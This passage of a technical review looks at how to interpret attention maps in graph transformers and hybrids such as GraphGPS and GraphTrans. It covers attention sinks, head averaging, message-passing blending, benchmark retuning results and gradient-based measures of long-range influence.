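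The threshold also affects how many stripes appear. The entries that El and colleagues kept would fill only about 4 columns in Cora, but 16 in Chameleon and 42 in Squirrel. This may be why they report more pronounced stripes in Chameleon and Squirrel. With a threshold of 0.001, a paper in Cora could also have a complete stripe while receiving only 0.1 per cent of each node's attention.

Stripes were also more pronounced in two-layer models, where the map is the product of both layers' attention maps. Multiplying them can create a stripe or move one to another column. If every node gives node 5 a weight of 0.6 in layer 2, and node 5 gives node 9 a weight of 0.7 in layer 1, then every entry in column 9 of the product is at least 0.42. Node 9 looks like a reference node, even if only node 5 attended to it.

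### How averaging brings out a stripe

Averaging over heads strengthens a stripe relative to the rest of the map. Suppose each head gives node 17 a weight of 0.3 in every row and gives the remaining 0.7 to one other node, which depends on the attending node and differs from head to head. In the average, node 17 keeps its weight of 0.3, while each 0.7 is divided by the number of heads.

| | Weight on node 17 | Largest weight on another node |
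|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mean of 8 heads | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Mean of 32 heads (4 layers of 8) | 0.30 | 0.02 |

In each head's map, the selective weights are more than twice as bright as the stripe, but in the mean of all 32 heads' maps, the stripe is almost 14 times as bright as any other entry. Little else would be visible in that mean map on an ordinary colour scale.

A single head can create a bright column in the mean attention map. If one of eight heads gives node 17 a weight of 0.9 and the other seven attend uniformly to 1,000 nodes, column 17 of the mean is over 100 times as bright as the rest. Rao and colleagues applied a background correction to each protein map before combining heads, which reduces this effect.

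### Attention sinks

In language models, many heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks and describes a widely discussed explanation. The softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so the head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. Its output can still be close to zero if most of the weight falls on a token with a very short value vector. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector one tenth of the usual length contributes 0.09 of that length, and the remaining tokens, with a total weight of 0.1, add at most about 0.1.

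Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found this combination in LLaMA3-8B. The first token's value vector is much shorter than the average for other tokens. Its key vector is also short but points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which gives it a high score. The first token received an average weight above 0.3 in 99 per cent of heads on ordinary text and in 91 per cent on random tokens, so the token's meaning can't be the main cause. Gu and colleagues also trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1, and no sinks appeared.

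*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink in softmax attention. In the task studied, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a softmax layer puts substantial weight on ordinary tokens where the output should be zero, their value vectors must be close to zero, but then the layer can't output their average at the trigger. A single layer with a small enough error must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. ReLU attention, which does not normalise the weights, can solve the same task with no weight on the first token.

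A head can also stop exchanging information between tokens if each token attends only to itself, which would give a bright diagonal in its attention map. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, show that a sink usually needs smaller parameters than a diagonal, and training penalises large parameters. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a head outputs zero if and only if it has a sink.

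In vision transformers, the sinks tend to be patches of background. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that adding register tokens draws this attention away from the patches and produces cleaner maps. In the image generators the paper examines, fixed tokens from the text template attract the most attention and also help convey the meaning of the prompt. Heavy attention from everywhere is therefore not enough to identify an idle head, which also requires checking the value vectors and the effect of removal.

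### Sinks on molecules

Researchers have only recently asked whether graph transformers form sinks. Liu, Yiu and colleagues argue in *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) that a graph has no natural sink, because it has no first token and all nodes start out as equally good targets. They multiply each head's output in GraphGPS by learned numbers between 0 and 1, so that a head can reduce its output directly. This improved on GraphGPS in all five benchmarks they tried. The result suggests that letting heads switch off helps, but it doesn't show that ordinary GraphGPS models lack sinks.

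Bismuth found that sinks, nodes that every other node attends to, are common in GraphGPS on ZINC, a set of molecules with about 23 atoms each. An atom counts as a sink in a head if it receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average, about seven times the uniform share. The sink rate is based on the largest share of heads in a layer that have the same sink. Averaging this share over molecules gives one value per layer, and the sink rate is the highest of these values.

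Bismuth compared GraphGPS with GRIT, a graph transformer without message passing that limits its attention scores. The last column gives the prediction error after removing all attention to the most-attended atom, divided by the error after doing the same for a random atom.

| | Sink rate | Attention to top atom, relative to uniform | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 0.09 | 2.6 | 2.06 |
| GRIT with dot-product scores | 0.68 | 13.1 | 1.22 |
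| Dot-product scores, no graph information | 0.53 | 9.4 | 1.15 |
| GraphGPS | 0.42 | 6.9 | 1.01 |
| GraphGPS without message passing | 0.51 | 8.3 | 1.11 |

Whether a node draws attention from all the others depends mostly on the scoring function. A dot-product score grows with the length of the attended node's representation, so an atom with a long representation can attract attention from every other atom. Doubling one atom's representation made it a sink in up to 39 per cent of heads in GRIT with dot-product scores and 12 per cent in GraphGPS, but at most 0.2 per cent in ordinary GRIT. El and colleagues' models also use dot products, so the same could happen there. Pages with many different words start with longer vectors unless the word features are normalised.

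The error ratios fit the sink explanation. In the dot-product models, the atom that receives the most attention matters little more than a random one, while in GRIT, which rarely forms sinks, it matters about twice as much. The ratio of 1.01 for GraphGPS stays low without its message-passing branch, though that branch may partly explain the ratio by making up for lost attention.

Bismuth also removed the same atoms while rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. This is a harsher test of a sink, because the sink's weight goes to atoms whose value vectors are not small. The ratio stayed at 1.00 for GraphGPS. It rose to 2.03 without message passing, but varied so much between runs that the increase may be due to chance.

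### When all rows are the same

Another experiment on GraphGPS shows that some tasks depend little on differences between rows. In *Understanding Virtual Nodes*, Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2024) replaced every row of the attention map with the mean row, so that each node receives the same global summary, as it would from a virtual node. Of the four scores, the first measures precision, the second measures error, and the other two measure accuracy.

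| | Normal attention | Mean row for every node |
|---|---|---|
| Peptides, function (higher is better) | 0.653 | 0.650 |
| Peptides, structure (lower is better) | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| MNIST images as graphs | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR10 images as graphs | 72.3% | 71.5% |

On the first three tasks, the model performs almost as well when all nodes attend in the same way, so comparing each node with a set of references cannot be essential there. On CIFAR10, the differences between rows help a little. They were also larger before the rows were made identical. Weights within a column typically varied by about 45 per cent of the uniform weight, against 4 to 17 per cent on the other tasks. However, a map with identical rows need not have a bright stripe, since uniform attention has identical rows and no stripe.

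### Massive activations and edge features

Sinks in language models often occur with massive activations, a few numbers in a token's representation that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. In *Massive Activations in Graph Neural Networks*, Bini, Marchand-Maillet and Sorbi (2024) looked for them in the graph transformers GraphTransformer, GraphiT and SAN. All three use edge features, such as the type of a chemical bond, when they compute attention. Bini and colleagues divided each edge activation by the median for its layer and compared trained models with untrained ones. Training produced ratios above 1,000 in many cases, and often above 10,000 for GraphTransformer on ZINC.

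On ZINC, massive activations occurred on single and double bonds but not on triple bonds, which make up 0.26 per cent of the edges. Bini and colleagues conclude that the model places them on uninformative edges and leaves the informative ones intact. The rarity of triple bonds could alone explain this pattern, so they added a dummy node to each molecule, joined to every atom by edges of two new types with no chemical meaning. After retraining, the massive activations moved to the new edges, although single bonds were still the most common type. This supports their interpretation, but the dummy node, unlike the atoms, is connected to every other node, which may matter as much as its lack of chemical meaning.

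Bini and colleagues shrank the massive activations by adding learned bias terms to the attention, which suggests that the activations had been acting as a bias. They describe the test loss as relatively unchanged, but on ZINC it rose for all three models, including from 0.13 to 0.31 for GraphiT. Since they studied only models with edge features, their results don't show whether edge features cause massive activations.

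The results also do not show that these models have attention sinks. The activations occur on edges between adjacent nodes, whereas a stripe is a pattern in the attention weights. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) suppressed each phenomenon in language models without suppressing the other or harming performance.

*When Graph Tokens Sink* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that receive graphs as tokens. It identified sinks by their large activations and found that these tokens did not always receive the most attention. In one model, LLaGA, the two strongest sinks were always padding, which fills the places of missing neighbours. Removing them changed accuracy on Cora from 88.4 to 88.0 per cent, while removing two other graph tokens at random lowered it to 80.5 per cent. The padding received more attention when the input contained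 fewer real neighbours, as one would expect if it absorbs attention that is not needed elsewhere.

### Telling reference nodes from sinks

The two explanations lead to different expectations, and researchers have tested some of them on graphs.

| Observation | Reference node | Sink | Results on graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the value vector | Normal or long | Very short | About a tenth of the mean for a virtual node in GraphGPS, when it received the most attention |
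| Removing attention to the node | Much worse than for a random node | Little worse | Little worse in dot-product models on molecules |
| Replacing the node with one of another class | Predictions change | Little effect | No results in these studies |
| Retraining with other random seeds | Nodes typical of their class | Nodes with unusual representations | No results in these studies |
| Adding a virtual node | Stripe stays on a real node | Stripe moves to the virtual node | Stripe usually stays on an atom in GraphGPS |

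The stripe in GraphGPS seems to have been a sink that stayed on an atom even after Bismuth added a virtual node, because removing attention to the most-attended node still did no more harm than removing attention to a random one. The virtual node received the most attention in only 10 per cent of molecules, which on its own would seem to favour reference nodes. On rings of identical atoms, where no atom can stand out, all of the attention went to the virtual node.

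Random seeds are a weaker test than they may seem. The page with the most words could have the longest representation in every run, and would then be the sink every time. Finding the same node across seeds would show that the stripe isn't an accident of training, but both explanations allow for that. (One of Carotti's city models also has a dominant node, which comes up later.)

The evidence from molecules favours sinks, and the model with dot-product scores and no graph information is the closest match to El and colleagues' unbiased models. But reference nodes are more plausible in their setting. Each molecule has new atoms, so a model can't learn to rely on particular ones. A model trained on Cora sees the same papers at every step, and El and colleagues trained on the labels of 40 per cent of the nodes, so it could learn which papers are good examples of a topic. El and colleagues did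 not measure value vectors or remove the reference nodes, and both checks would be easy on such small models.

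## Reading the global attention of a hybrid model

Wu and colleagues illustrate GraphTrans with the attention map of a single graph, the syntax tree of a short Python method. The nodes are parts of the program, and the model has to predict the words in the method's name. In the first transformer layer, node 17 gives a large weight to node 8, which is five hops away. Wu and colleagues take the map as qualitative evidence that long-range relationships matter.

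Global attention is harder to interpret in a hybrid than in a pure transformer. Message passing has usually mixed information between nodes before they attend to each other, and in parallel designs such as GraphGPS, the message-passing branch also contributes to the output but doesn't appear in the attention map.

### What the step from node 17 to node 8 assumes

The tree comes at random from the validation data of Code2, a benchmark of about 450,000 Python methods. It has fewer than 20 nodes, while the average tree has 125. With so few nodes, uniform attention would already give each one a weight of about 0.05. To get from the entry in row 17 and column 8 to a claim about long-range relations, one has to assume that:

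- The weight is larger than an untrained model would produce. The map has roughly 300 entries between different nodes, and some will be large by chance.
- The entry refers to node 8 itself rather than to its surroundings.
- Node 8 passes on something substantial, so it isn't an attention sink. Wu and colleagues note that some nodes in the map receive heavy weights from many others at any distance, as a sink would.
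- What node 17 receives goes on to affect the prediction. GraphTrans predicts from its summary token, so node 17's update matters only if that token draws on node 17 later, directly or through other nodes.
- Other trees show similar patterns.

Wu and colleagues also froze a trained graph network that had a virtual node and trained a transformer on top of it. The F1 score on test data rose from 0.157 to 0.162, and it reached 0.173 when they let the graph network keep training too. They conclude that the transformer learns information that the graph network alone has difficulty learning.

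The gain may come from the transformer's extra layers or its new way of reading out the prediction, rather than from relations between distant nodes, because the virtual node already connected every pair of nodes in two steps. The readout alone makes a large difference. In another comparison, GraphTrans scored 0.178 with its summary token but only 0.151 when it averaged the final representations of all nodes. The averaging version still let every node attend to every other, yet it scored the same as a graph network without a transformer.

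On Code2, a transformer that received none of the tree's edges scored 0.167, better than the 0.150 to 0.160 of the standard graph networks in the comparison. Gathering information from the whole program therefore helps, but a model can do that without relating particular nodes to each other across the tree.

### Attention to a region

Suppose a message-passing layer replaces each node's representation with the mean of its own and its neighbours' representations. On a path A–B–C–D–E–F–G, node D's new representation is the mean of the original representations of C, D and E. A distant node that attends only to D then receives D's original features at one-third weight, and the rest comes equally from C and E.

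If the distant node instead gives half of its attention to C and half to E, it still receives one third of D's features, because C and E each also hold a third of D and 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. D therefore contributes equally under both attention maps, even though its weight is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

If *M* is the table of these averaging weights and the model has *K* such layers before the attention step, the share of each node's *original* features is

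$$\tilde{A} = A\,M^{K}.$$

This corrected map still leaves out the learned matrices and nonlinear functions of the message-passing layers, but it indicates how far the blending spreads.

GraphTrans uses four message-passing layers on Code2. On a long path, four rounds of averaging leave a node with 19/81, or 23 per cent, of its own features. The rest comes from nodes up to four hops away on either side. If node 17 attends to node 8 at a distance of five hops, the features it receives originate at these distances from node 17:

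| Distance from node 17 | Share of what node 8 passes on |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 hops | 38% |
| 5 hops (node 8 itself) | 23% |
| 6 to 9 hops | 38% |

More than a third of the content comes from nodes whose information had already reached node 17 through message passing. The shares would differ in the real model, because the tree has branches and ends and trained layers don't average evenly. But an attention weight on a node five hops away can still partly bring in information from nearby nodes again.

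The version of GraphTrans that performs best on Code2 adds a virtual node to the message-passing layers. Every node's representation can then contain information from the entire tree before attention begins, so hop distance is even less useful for tracing where that information came from.

### What the other branch adds

The four-node line A–B–C–D from the first section shows what the attention map of a parallel hybrid such as GraphGPS leaves out. Node A's global weights were 0.15, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.40, and its local weights were 0.27 on itself and 0.73 on B. Suppose that a layer uses both, that all value vectors point the same way, and that their length is constant within each branch. The shares of B and D in what the two branches add to A depend on the relative lengths:

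| Length of global values relative to local ones | Share from B | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The global attention map is identical in all three rows and gives D a weight of 0.40, but D's actual share varies tenfold. Comparing the lengths of the two branches' outputs would distinguish these cases. It would not show how much the prediction depends on each branch, because later layers may use only one of the outputs, or the two may partly cancel. To measure that dependence, a researcher has to change or remove a branch.

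### Hybrids trained on city maps

Carotti read the attention maps of hybrids and then switched off their global branch. The main task is to predict how much greenery is visible from the street in each hexagonal cell of a city. The inputs include population, the number of buildings and how much sky is visible. In the experiments described here, the models were trained on Amsterdam, Berlin, Edinburgh and Milan, with Paris as the unseen city.

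The thesis compares a GAT, a Performer and two hybrids of them. One hybrid keeps its branches separate until the end. The other, called layer-wise, adds them together in every layer, as GraphGPS does.

Performer never computes an attention map, so Carotti had to reconstruct one. It turns each query and key into a short list of *m* non-negative numbers, *φ*(*q*) and *φ*(*k*), whose dot product takes the place of the exponentiated score. To obtain the map, Carotti ran the model up to the chosen layer, extracted the queries and keys, and calculated

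$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)}{\sum_{l}\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_l)} .$$

The result describes the weights that the layer effectively uses, though not those of a softmax.

The formula also restricts what such a map can look like. Rearranging it gives

$$\alpha_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{m} w_{ir}\,p_{rj}, \qquad p_{rj} = \frac{\phi_r(k_j)}{\sum_l \phi_r(k_l)},$$

where the $w_{ir}$ are non-negative and sum to 1 for each cell. Every row is thus a blend of the same *m* patterns. A head could confine each cell's attention to its immediate neighbourhood only if cells with no neighbours in common used different patterns. In a city of 1,000 cells that would take more than 100 patterns. With fewer, some attention has to go further away, so part of the global look of a Performer map can come from the approximation.

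### Hop profiles without learning

To summarise the maps, Carotti merged the heads, multiplied the layers, kept each cell's 25 strongest targets and counted how many hops away they were. The three types of model had different profiles:

- The GAT had three steps, at zero, one and two hops.
- The Performer had a roughly bell-shaped profile centred on a larger distance that varied by city, with a long tail.
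- The hybrids had a peak at short distances and a continuous tail of longer links.

Uniform attention would produce much the same three shapes. A hexagonal cell has six neighbours and twelve cells at two hops, so a two-layer GAT can reach only 19 cells, including the cell itself, and all of them fit into a list of 25. The GAT's steps therefore follow from the grid and the number of layers, regardless of the learned weights.

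In a Performer with nearly uniform attention, tiny differences would determine which 25 cells are listed. The profile would then follow the distribution of distances between random pairs of cells, which also has a hump whose position depends on the size of the city.

For the hybrid, Carotti's merging rule gives cells near the attending cell far more weight than the rest of the city, even if attention is uniform in both branches. The 19 cells within two hops would rank first, leaving six places for cells elsewhere. The resulting profile would have a large peak at short distances and a long tail, like the reported one. The profiles confirm that the maps reflect the architectures, but finding a learned preference for distance would require a comparison with untrained models.

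In Carotti's other task, by contrast, the target depends mainly on local information. It is an artificial travel speed calculated from properties such as the speed limit and nearby traffic lights. On two unseen cities, the mean squared error was 73.8 for the GAT, 79.6 for the Performer and 73.7 for the layer-wise hybrid. The hybrid's global attention barely reduced the error, yet a Performer's attention map would be dense on this task too.

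### Berlin and Paris

On a map of Berlin, Carotti drew each cell's two strongest links. The GAT's links formed many small clusters, while most of the Performer's links went to a single cell. The layer-wise hybrid had both dense local links and long links to one dominant cell. Carotti suggests that the model compares every cell with this one, which would sharpen the contrast between green and built-up areas but work poorly in a city unlike the training cities. Alternatively, the dominant cell could be an attention sink that contributes little. Removing heavily attended areas, which Carotti proposes as future work, would help to decide between these explanations.

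In Paris, the Performer again concentrated on a dominant cell, but the hybrid's strongest links were all local. A few long links appeared only when Carotti drew many more links per cell. They connected two large green areas with each other and with places in the centre. Carotti hypothesizes that in an unfamiliar city the hybrid relies mainly on local information and adds a few selective long-range links.

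The contrast between the two cities may exaggerate the change in the model. When the local and global maps differ strongly, the merging rule keeps the larger of the two weights for each pair of cells. If a cell attends evenly to itself and its six neighbours, each local weight is about 1/7 (0.14). In a single layer, a distant cell with a global weight of 0.20 would then appear among the top two links, but one with a weight of 0.10 would not. Halving the global weight on the dominant cell could therefore remove every long link from the drawing, even though the global branch still attends to that cell.

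### Switching off the global branch

To test whether the global branch matters in Paris, Carotti set the branch's contributions to the node representations to zero and ran the layer-wise hybrid again. The predicted map had less contrast, and the edges of the large green areas blurred. In a two-dimensional projection of the final representations, cells with a lot of greenery also stood out less from the others. Carotti takes this as support for the idea that a few long-range links sharpen the boundaries.

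The intervention shows that this trained model's predictions depend on its Performer branch. It doesn't isolate the effect of the long links in the drawing, because it removes everything the branch does, including each cell's attention to itself and to nearby cells. Even a branch that added the same vector to every cell could affect the contrast, because the layer normalises the sum and passes it through a multilayer perceptron.

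Setting the branch to zero has the same drawback as zeroing a removed head, so a gentler test would be to replace each cell's global update with the average over all cells. If the boundaries stayed sharp, differences between the rows of the attention map would not be causing them. Removing only the long links would test Carotti's explanation more directly.

The comparison is visual, so it doesn't show whether the blurred version is less accurate. Carotti calls the evidence primarily qualitative and the tools "descriptive rather than causal", and presents the explanations as hypotheses for further testing. Carotti also notes that the greenery task has no clear long-range dependencies, since most of the signal is local.

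### Accuracy without global attention

Removing the global branch from a trained model shows whether that model relies on it. Another test is to train the best possible model without global attention and see whether it does worse. For several years, researchers used the *Long Range Graph Benchmark* (2022) for this comparison. Its tasks were supposed to depend strongly on distant nodes, and graph transformers originally did much better on them than message-passing networks.

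In *Where Did the Gap Go?*, Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023) retrained three message-passing networks and GraphGPS with better settings and the same limit of 500,000 parameters. Two of the tasks concern peptides (short chains of amino acids). In two others, PascalVOC-SP and COCO-SP, the nodes are small regions of a photograph, and the model must identify the object each region belongs to. The table covers these four tasks and gives the best of the three message-passing networks for each.

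| | Message passing, original | Message passing, tuned | GraphGPS, original | GraphGPS, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides, function (higher is better) | 0.607 | 0.686 | 0.654 | 0.653 |
| Peptides, structure (lower is better) | 0.336 | 0.246 | 0.250 | 0.251 |
| PascalVOC-SP (higher is better) | 0.287 | 0.388 | 0.375 | 0.444 |
| COCO-SP (higher is better) | 0.264 | 0.292 | 0.341 | 0.388 |

All three tuned message-passing networks overtook GraphGPS on both peptide tasks, but GraphGPS kept a clear lead on the two image tasks. The benchmark's fifth task is to predict which distant atoms of a molecule lie close together in space. The ranking of the tuned models on that task depended on how the predictions were scored.

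Most of the gap between message-passing networks and graph transformers on the structure task came from the final prediction step, not from how nodes communicate. The original message-passing networks averaged the nodes' representations and made the prediction with a single linear layer. Replacing that layer with a two-layer perceptron closed almost the entire gap. Tönshoff and colleagues explain that the targets seem to depend nonlinearly on global information. A graph transformer can process this information nonlinearly inside its layers, while a message-passing network needs to do so after the averaging.

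An attention map from GraphGPS on peptides would still show weight on distant atoms. The performance gap would once have seemed to confirm that this weight was useful, but the comparison no longer supports that conclusion.

Luo, Shi and Wu (2025) extended the comparison to 14 data sets in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*. They gave three older message-passing networks six common improvements, including residual connections and positional encodings. These networks ranked among the top three on every data set and first on eight. However, in the molecule and image benchmark tables that include GraphGPS, the transformers' scores came from their original papers. If those transformers were also poorly tuned, this comparison is biased towards message passing, as the earlier one was towards transformers.

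Strong results without attention don't prove that a task is local either. Luo and colleagues used networks with 3 to 20 layers, and 20 layers of message passing can carry information 20 hops.

Global attention seems to help in some cases. *When Does Global Attention Help?* (2025) separated the effects of message passing, global attention and extra input encodings on seven data sets of atoms and molecules. Well-designed message-passing networks were a strong baseline, and combining them with global attention gave the clearest gains for properties that depend on long-range interactions. It is generally hard to know which tasks depend on such interactions. In *LRIM*, Mathys, Christiansen and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks either cannot guarantee that their tasks require distant information or have other limitations.

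### Measuring how far influence reaches

Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, measure distance with derivatives instead of attention weights. If $x_v$ is the input at node *v* and $y_u$ the output at node *u*, the range at *u* is

$$\hat{\rho}_u = \frac{\sum_v \left|\dfrac{\partial y_u}{\partial x_v}\right| d(u,v)}{\sum_v \left|\dfrac{\partial y_u}{\partial x_v}\right|},$$

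where *d*(*u*, *v*) is the distance between the nodes, for example in hops. This is the average distance to the nodes that influence *u*, weighted by how strongly a small change in each one's input affects the output at *u*.

The formula follows from three requirements. It must count only influences on *u*. If *u* depends on a single node *r* hops away, the range must be *r*. When separate influences combine, the range must be the average of their ranges, weighted by strength. Bamberger and colleagues prove that no other measure meets these requirements for linear functions with one number per node, and they use derivatives to extend the measure to neural networks.

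The derivative of the final output with respect to the original input includes the effects of blending by message passing, the value vectors and both branches of a hybrid. In the four-node example, if the attention weights stay fixed when the inputs change, the range of the combined update is 0.82 hops when the global value vectors are a tenth as long as the local ones, 1.22 when they are equally long, and 1.61 when they are ten times as long. The global attention map has an average distance of 1.70 hops in all three cases.

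Bamberger and colleagues first tested the measure on artificial tasks with a known range. As networks learned to solve these tasks almost perfectly, the networks' range approached that of the tasks. No model solves the real benchmarks perfectly, so for those they compared several architectures and checked whether the ones with a longer range also performed better. They used the tuned settings of Tönshoff and colleagues and added a transformer without message passing and a message-passing network with a virtual node.

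On PascalVOC-SP, message-passing networks settled at a range of 2 to 3 hops, while GraphGPS and the pure transformer settled at about 10. Models with a longer range tended to perform better, which suggests that information from distant regions of the photograph is useful. On both peptide tasks, message-passing networks stayed at about 1 hop. GraphGPS and the transformer had longer ranges but performed worst.

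The peptide result fits the explanation about the final perceptron. Bamberger and colleagues measured range before the model combines the atoms' representations into one. A property may depend on the whole molecule even if no atom needs information from a distant one, as long as the model can combine the atoms' separate contributions at the end. This also agrees with Southern and colleagues' finding that replacing every attention row with the mean row hardly affected GraphGPS on peptides.

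Range, like attention, needs to be compared with a baseline. A photograph in PascalVOC-SP has about 480 regions, roughly a 22-by-22 grid. The average distance between two regions would be about 15 hops if each had four neighbours and about 10 if each had eight. Regions actually have between five and six neighbours on average. A range of about 10 is therefore no longer than one would expect if every region had equal influence. The link between range and performance, and GraphGPS's lead after tuning, are better evidence that distance matters on this task than the range of 10 itself.

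Range can also show when a model with global attention behaves locally, which the total weight on distant nodes cannot. Bamberger and colleagues report that graph transformers can learn a short range on Cora, where nearby papers are most informative.

### Attention against gradients on GraphGPS

A student project, *Interpreting Graph Transformers for Long-Range Interactions*, compares attention with a gradient-based method on GraphGPS. Its attention method rescales each layer's map so that the smallest weight becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, then averages the layers. For a given node, it either selects the nodes with the highest weights and connects them by shortest paths, or selects only from the node's neighbours. The resulting small subgraph serves as the explanation.

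The other method applies integrated gradients to the edges, with all edges switched off as the blank input.

The project tested both on a small version of BA-Shapes with ten house-shaped groups. A characterisation score measures whether removing the explanation changes the prediction and whether the explanation alone preserves it. Integrated gradients scored 65.06 and attention 50.32, ahead of the two other explainers. But attention had a low F1 score for finding the edges of the houses. The project concludes that an explanation may reflect what the model does even if it doesn't match the structure the designers intended.

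That conclusion is possible, but the two methods examine different parts of the hybrid. In GraphGPS, the edges enter each layer through message passing, while the attention maps come from the global branch. If the positional encodings stay fixed, switching edges on and off directly changes only message passing. Integrated gradients may therefore have an advantage when the model's predictions depend mostly on message passing, and the attention method can find important edges only indirectly.

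Another problem is that rescaling each layer makes nearly uniform attention count as much as highly selective attention. A layer whose weights all lie between 0.012 and 0.014 gets the same spread from 0 to 1 as a layer with weights from 0 to 0.9. The project also tested the methods on one graph from PascalVOC-SP, where integrated gradients and attention again had the two highest characterisation scores.

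### Communication or memory

In many graph benchmarks, researchers train a model on some nodes of one large graph and test it on others. In *Global Communication or Graph-Specific Memory?*, Shirzad and Sutherland (2026) argue that good results in this setting don't show that distant nodes need to communicate.

Their argument applies to Performer and other methods that avoid computing the full attention map. Such a layer first adds up information from all nodes in two sums,

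$$S = \sum_j \phi(k_j)\,v_j^{\top}, \qquad z = \sum_j \phi(k_j),$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector of node *j*. Each node then uses its own query to read from these sums:

$$o_i = \frac{S^{\top}\phi(q_i)}{z\cdot\phi(q_i)} .$$

All global information passes through *S* and *z*, which work as a shared memory whose size does not depend on the number of nodes. In a trained model, this memory stays the same as long as the graph and its features do not change. One can therefore store it and delete the step that computes it without changing the predictions. Shirzad and Sutherland confirmed this for four graph transformers on four data sets.

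They then replaced the memory with a table of random numbers before training and let the model learn those numbers like any other parameters. In 14 of the 16 comparisons, accuracy was within one percentage point of the original model's, and in 11 it was higher. The two larger differences, of 2.0 and 2.4 points, went in opposite directions. On three large road networks, two of the models also performed about equally well with computed and learned memories.

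The version with a learned memory has no keys for its nodes, so it has no global attention map. On these benchmarks, a version without attention between distant nodes is about as accurate as the original model, so a striking map from the original can't be evidence that its accuracy required such attention.

Shirzad and Sutherland also designed a task that depends on distant nodes. Each node has eight random numbers and a description of how close it is to 64 landmark nodes. The model has to predict a weighted average of the random numbers of all nodes, with more weight on nodes in similar positions relative to the landmarks. They gave this task to a network with two layers of message passing, which can carry information only two hops.

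| | Cora | Actor | Amazon Photo | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the target beyond two hops (median) | 94.5% | 97.9% | 77.6% | 99.8% |
| R² of the two-hop network | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.93 |

The network predicts well on three of the four graphs although it never receives most of the information that defines the target. This is possible because the random numbers are fixed. The sums needed for the target form a table of 64 × 8 constants, which the network can learn from the training nodes and store in its parameters. To apply them to a new node, it needs only that node's position relative to the landmarks.

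A model that had learned to communicate should respond correctly when its inputs change. Shirzad and Sutherland altered the features or edges of Cora and Actor, then tested each trained model both with its memory recomputed and with its old memory. After changes to the features, the two versions performed almost identically, so the models had not learned how the memory should depend on the inputs. After changes to the edges, the results were mixed. A control model with the correct queries and keys built in benefited from recomputing its memory, which shows that recomputing could help on this task. Training on 16 altered graphs did not generally teach the models to use the recomputed memory.

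Computing the memory may still help during training. Shirzad and Sutherland give an example in which the memory holds two numbers that should both be 1. A training node reads the first and a test node reads the second. If the model computes both numbers from one shared parameter, learning the first also corrects the second. If it learns them separately, starting from 0, the second stays at 0 and the test prediction is wrong.

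The range measure can distinguish models that have the same accuracy. A model that stores its memory makes the same predictions on the original graph as one that computes it, but changes at distant nodes no longer affect its output through the memory, so its range can be much shorter. Range measures how a model would respond to a change, not whether it needed that response to score well on a fixed graph.

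The argument applies to GraphGPS with Performer attention, which passes information between nodes through a small shared memory. It does not apply to GraphGPS with full attention, which has no such memory, or to tasks such as Code2, where every test graph is new. It applies only partly to Carotti's hybrids. Their global branch has this kind of memory, and some of their test cells belong to cities in the training data, but Paris was not in that data. Running the model on Paris with the memory computed for Berlin would show whether the global branch uses information about Paris or only supplies a fixed reference.
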